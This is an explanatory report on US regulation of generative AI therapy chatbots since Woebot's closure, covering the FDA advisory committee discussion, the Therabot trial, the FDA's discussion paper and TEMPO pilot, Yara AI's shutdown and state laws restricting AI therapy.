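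Clinicians, investors and competitors appear to have said little publicly about the closure under their own names, and nobody prominent seems to have used it to defend the FDA's demands. The nearest thing to a defense came from Nicholas Jacobson, a Dartmouth researcher who helped develop Therabot, a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. In Geisel School of Medicine's *Regulators Struggle to Keep Up with the Fast-Moving and Complicated Landscape*, he called for "much greater caution" in the field. Jacobson was talking about AI therapy in general, not Woebot, and his call for caution does not imply support for every FDA requirement. But he thought the field was moving too fast even though he was developing the kind of product Darcy found so hard to get through regulation.

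Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched an AI therapy platform called Yara AI in 2024 and shut it down the next year because he had decided it was too dangerous, Lazzaro (2025) reported that November in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*. He blamed the risks of the technology itself, whereas Darcy had blamed the demands of regulation for the closure of Woebot, a scripted chatbot.

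## US rules for AI therapy since the closure

By late 2026 the FDA had only begun to fill the regulatory gap Darcy complained about. It had asked experts and the public how to test therapy products built on LLMs, and it was letting one company offer an AI therapist to Medicare patients in a pilot. But it had issued no guidance specific to such products, and there was no sign that it had authorized any of them. Meanwhile, several states had restricted AI therapy.

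### The FDA's hypothetical AI therapist

On November 6, 2025, four months after Woebot closed, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about generative AI products for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the hypothetical case the panel discussed. A patient with major depressive disorder has become tearful under stress and keeps refusing therapy, but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes an LLM that imitates talking with a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

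This product would go further than Rejoyn or MamaLift Plus, which supplement a clinician's care. The hypothetical patient has turned down therapy, so the LLM would be their only therapy.

Members of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee thought an LLM therapy product could reach people in rural areas and shorten waits, but they feared that it would miss signs of danger, give made-up advice or encourage overuse. They wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The psychiatrist John Torous suggested several, including medication, a walk or a chatbot that talks about something non-medical (Craven, 2025, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*). Patients might do better with the LLM than on a waiting list just because they have something to talk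 to. If they do better than patients who chat with a similar bot about films, the therapy itself is probably helping.

The committee also wanted trials to admit patients with complicated conditions, measure how well people function in daily life, and count the safety events the software misses. If the software misses 3 of 100 participants who mention suicidal thoughts, its false-negative rate is 3%. Neither FDA record of the meeting gives an acceptable rate, so a company in Woebot Health's position would still not know how many conversations to test.

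Panel members favored starting with clinicians supervising the software and allowing it more independence only as evidence accumulated. A clinician should examine the patient before prescribing, partly to rule out physical causes, and agree on a plan in case symptoms worsen. The app could include a one-tap button for reaching emergency help. Wayne Goodman, a psychiatrist on the panel, wanted regular reports on patients he prescribed the app to, as he would expect from a therapist he referred them to.

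Once the product was on sale, the company would watch for declining performance, excessive use and harm, and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report problems. The label would state that users were talking to an AI, what the product was for, who could prescribe it, how the company used their data and what to do in a crisis. Several members also wanted the label to include the underlying model's name.

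The FDA then asked the panel about selling the product over the counter. Members would consider this only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. One member, Ray Dorsey, wanted years of safety data from thousands of people first. Members were more worried about software that diagnosed depression by itself, and most worried about children. The chair, Ami Bhatt, told the FDA that the question about children left the committee "a little bit speechless."

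### The Therabot trial

The best-known evidence for a generative AI therapist comes from Therabot. The psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began developing it at Dartmouth in 2019. Valley News' *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) called it the first generative AI mental-health chatbot to show clinical results in a published trial. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that early versions trained on peer-support forums and therapy transcripts had given unsafe or ineffective replies. The team then had experts write example conversations based on CBT and trained the model on those.

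Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 US adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to four weeks of Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on the PHQ-9, the questionnaire the first Woebot trial also used, fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

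The 3.5-point gap is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the Woebot and ebook groups at the end of the 2017 trial, but the two trials are hard to compare because an ebook is a tougher control than a waiting list. The FDA's committee advised against relying on waiting lists, so Therabot's developers would probably need another trial to win authorization.

Jacobson told the committee that staff monitored every Therabot message in near real time during the trial and intervened when necessary, so the results can't establish how safe the chatbot would be without this supervision. The trial fits the committee's idea of a supervised first step, but a company with a million users could not easily have staff read every message.

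### A discussion paper instead of guidance

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. According to the law firm Katten, the paper proposes sorting products by the clinical significance of what they do and by how independently they act. Software that suggests a breathing exercise for a therapist to approve would presumably rank low on both, while software that decides alone whether a suicidal user needs an ambulance would rank high.

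The paper also proposes a "competency assessment" modeled on the training of physicians. The company would first test its product on benchmarks without patients, then confirm the results in clinical use. After release, the company might have to monitor both its product and the foundation model, the general-purpose model, often another company's, on which the product is built. Monitoring the foundation model matters because it can become obsolete, as has the OpenAI model that wrote most of the replies in Woebot Health's LLM trial.

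These ideas address the questions Darcy said the FDA had left open, but companies can't rely on them. According to its web page, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by the October 19 deadline.

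Developers also have several more general documents to work from:

| FDA document | Status in late 2026 | Use to the developer of an LLM therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Managing AI-enabled devices and applying to sell them | Draft since January 2025 | General recommendations on testing and monitoring |
| Predetermined change control plans | Final; current version from August 2025 | How to get planned updates approved in advance |
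| General wellness products | Final; revised January 2026 | Which claims avoid device regulation |
| Clinical evidence for digital mental-health treatments | Planned, with no date | Probably the most relevant to trial design |
| Generative AI-enabled devices | Discussion paper, August 2026 | Ideas the FDA is considering |

Before Woebot closed, Darcy's team had some general FDA advice on AI, but it was only a draft and was not specific to therapy.

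Change control plans could help with one of the company's problems, the prospect of starting again whenever it replaced its model. In such a plan, the developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. But Guerrieri asked at the November meeting how specific a plan could be for generative AI. A company can't easily describe the behavior of a model that another company has not yet released, though it can precisely describe an update to its list of banned words.

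*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a tracker published by the app company Veisund, is partly the source for the status of the drafts. On September 29, 2026, Moen counted 1,614 authorizations on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and found no generative AI product for a mental-health condition. The tracker has at least one error. It says the FDA had done nothing publicly since the November 2025 meeting, which overlooks the discussion paper. The finding that no such product had been authorized is still plausible, because the director of the FDA's device center told the committee at that meeting that there were none, and coverage of the FDA's pilot in August 2026 described the AI therapist in it as unauthorized.

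The FDA continued to clear more conventional software. On July 30, 2026, it cleared Motivista, a prescription app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation, for use alongside a clinician's care. Moen notes that the app is not conversational AI.

### A pilot that allows sales before authorization

The FDA has gone further in practice than in its guidance. In December 2025 it announced the Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot. Under the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company can ask the agency not to enforce some requirements, including marketing authorization. In return, the company must collect data on patient outcomes, and the FDA expects it to apply for authorization later.

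The exemption applies only within ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. The software must also be intended for use with clinician-supervised treatment and must not pose a potentially serious risk. The FDA plans to choose about ten companies for each of four groups of conditions.

Two of the first four participants offer mental-health products, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. SonderMind's app is for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication. Limbic's product, Unpacked, is much closer to the AI therapist the committee discussed. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy with Medicare enrollees* describes an AI voice agent that phones patients for 20-minute CBT sessions. Clinicians review session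 content, receive real-time safety alerts and can take over.

Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, made a complaint similar to Darcy's, that the existing rules predate generative AI. But without waiting for new rules, Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, and got permission to treat patients while it gathers more evidence.

TEMPO resembles the FDA's pandemic policy, which also let companies sell treatment software without prior authorization, but the FDA now selects each company and asks for a plan to monitor patients. Woebot Health might have been a reasonable candidate, since it had clinical studies and a certified quality system, but applications opened six months after its app closed. The pilot would have done little for WB001, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over and few of its members have just given birth.

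Payment is also becoming somewhat easier. According to Guerrieri, Medicare has been able to pay since 2025 for behavioral therapy software that the FDA has authorized under 882.5801. But Bradley Karlin, who works for a federal health research agency, told the committee that payers did not yet cover stand-alone conversational products and worried about how few people kept using most digital tools, which was also a weakness of Woebot's postpartum program.

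### The wellness label and Yara AI

A company can still avoid FDA review by selling its chatbot as a low-risk wellness product. The 2026 wellness guidance does not mention AI, according to Moen, so the usual test of the company's claims applies to LLMs as it did to Woebot's script. Slingshot AI takes this route with Ash, an app that uses generative AI to help people with stress and relationships. Its psychologist, Thomas Hull, told the FDA's committee that Ash repeatedly informs users that it can't diagnose them. He asked the committee to affirm that such products can remain low-risk. Instead, members called for a more precise line between wellness and therapy.

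Darcy's remaining team could therefore still try to avoid the FDA, as it intended to in July 2025, by offering a wellness product. The minutes of the November meeting don't list anyone from Woebot Health among the public speakers.

A company can't control what users bring up in a conversation, however it markets its app. Someone may open a wellness app to complain about work and, ten minutes later, write that they no longer want to live. Joe Braidwood, the founder of Yara AI, came to see this as the central problem. In a LinkedIn post that Lazzaro quoted, he wrote that AI could help with everyday stress and poor sleep but became dangerous when a user was in crisis or deeply traumatized. Users move between these states, and some don't recognize how unwell they are.

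Yara's developers tried to handle this with two modes, one that offered emotional support and another that ended the support and steered the user toward human help as quickly as possible. Switching modes in time depends on detecting the change in the user early enough. Braidwood thought LLMs were poor at spotting small signs that build up over weeks, such as a user sleeping a little less and mentioning friends a little less often.

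Braidwood's decision is weak evidence about how often such products cause harm. He said nothing alarming had happened on Yara, which had only a few thousand users. He was alarmed by news from elsewhere, particularly OpenAI's statement that more than a million people a week told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Yara had also run out of money in July 2025. Braidwood said his safety concerns made him reluctant to pitch to an interested investor, and that a new Illinois law made fundraising harder because the company would have to show that it wasn't exposing itself to legal liability.

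### State laws

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had banned them by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A different list, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), names six states with laws on AI therapy or mental-health chatbots. It includes Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them, and omits Colorado and Maine.

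The word "ban" also covers different rules. Two of the earliest laws, as the states enacted them in 2025, show how:

- **Illinois** prohibits any person or company from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions independently. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. Fines reach $10,000 per violation.
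- **Nevada** prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental-health care. They also may not supply AI programmed to do work that would count as such care if a person did it. Clinicians may use AI for administrative work, and self-help products are exempt if they do not claim to provide professional care. Fines reach $15,000.

A wellness label offers less protection under the Illinois law than with the FDA. Illinois defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, whether or not they are meant to treat a disease. A company that sold Andre's exercise there as a way to manage stress at work would probably have to argue that it was self-help material. That argument is easy for a workbook, but harder for a chatbot that asks Andre what he is thinking and responds to his answer.

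Clinical supervision may not be enough to make an AI therapy service legal in Illinois. Limbic's clinicians oversee Unpacked, but an AI conducts the CBT sessions, and the Illinois law appears to bar even licensed professionals from using AI this way. State law still applies when the FDA chooses not to enforce its own rules, so a company could have the FDA's permission to treat Medicare patients and still be unable to offer the same service in Illinois.

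More states may follow. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice, California Lawmakers Try to Set Some Limits* (Ibarra, 2026) reported on a California bill that would let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. California was not on Ruder's list two months later.

Many states have chosen lighter rules for companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that these laws mainly require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors and have a procedure for crises. The laws also forbid false claims about professional licenses. Such laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii by September 2026, and nine more states' laws take effect in 2027.

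### Easier authorization or stricter limits

People who want easier authorization point out that patients already use chatbots that nobody has tested for therapy. They argue that if the rules make it too expensive to develop a tested product, those patients will use ChatGPT instead. Jacobson warned the FDA against approving products only for single diagnoses or only on prescription, since many patients have several conditions and models change quickly. Small companies asked for clearer evidence requirements and lower fees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported sorting products by risk but warned that poorly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

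Critics respond that popularity is not evidence of benefit. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee On Digital Health* that depression comes and goes without treatment, so only a randomized controlled trial can show that a product works. She opposed the 510(k) route for generative AI because no similar device is on the market to compare it with. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow a label telling them to seek it.

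Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted companies to show before approval how they would handle changes in a model's behavior. He feared that the FDA would otherwise approve products first and look for problems later, and that companies might then use the approval to defend against compensation claims from patients they had harmed. In its written testimony, Public Citizen added that the FDA had already authorized a video game for ADHD that did little, if anything, for most symptoms.

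The critics are right about control groups, and trials that include them need not be prohibitively expensive. Curio enrolled 141 women in a sham-controlled trial in about five weeks. Dorsey's standard of several years of data from thousands of people would be much harder for a startup to meet, but he proposed it for over-the-counter treatment of depression, where no clinician would monitor the patient. For supervised products, a sham-controlled trial followed by close monitoring would answer most of the critics' objections at a cost some small companies have already met.
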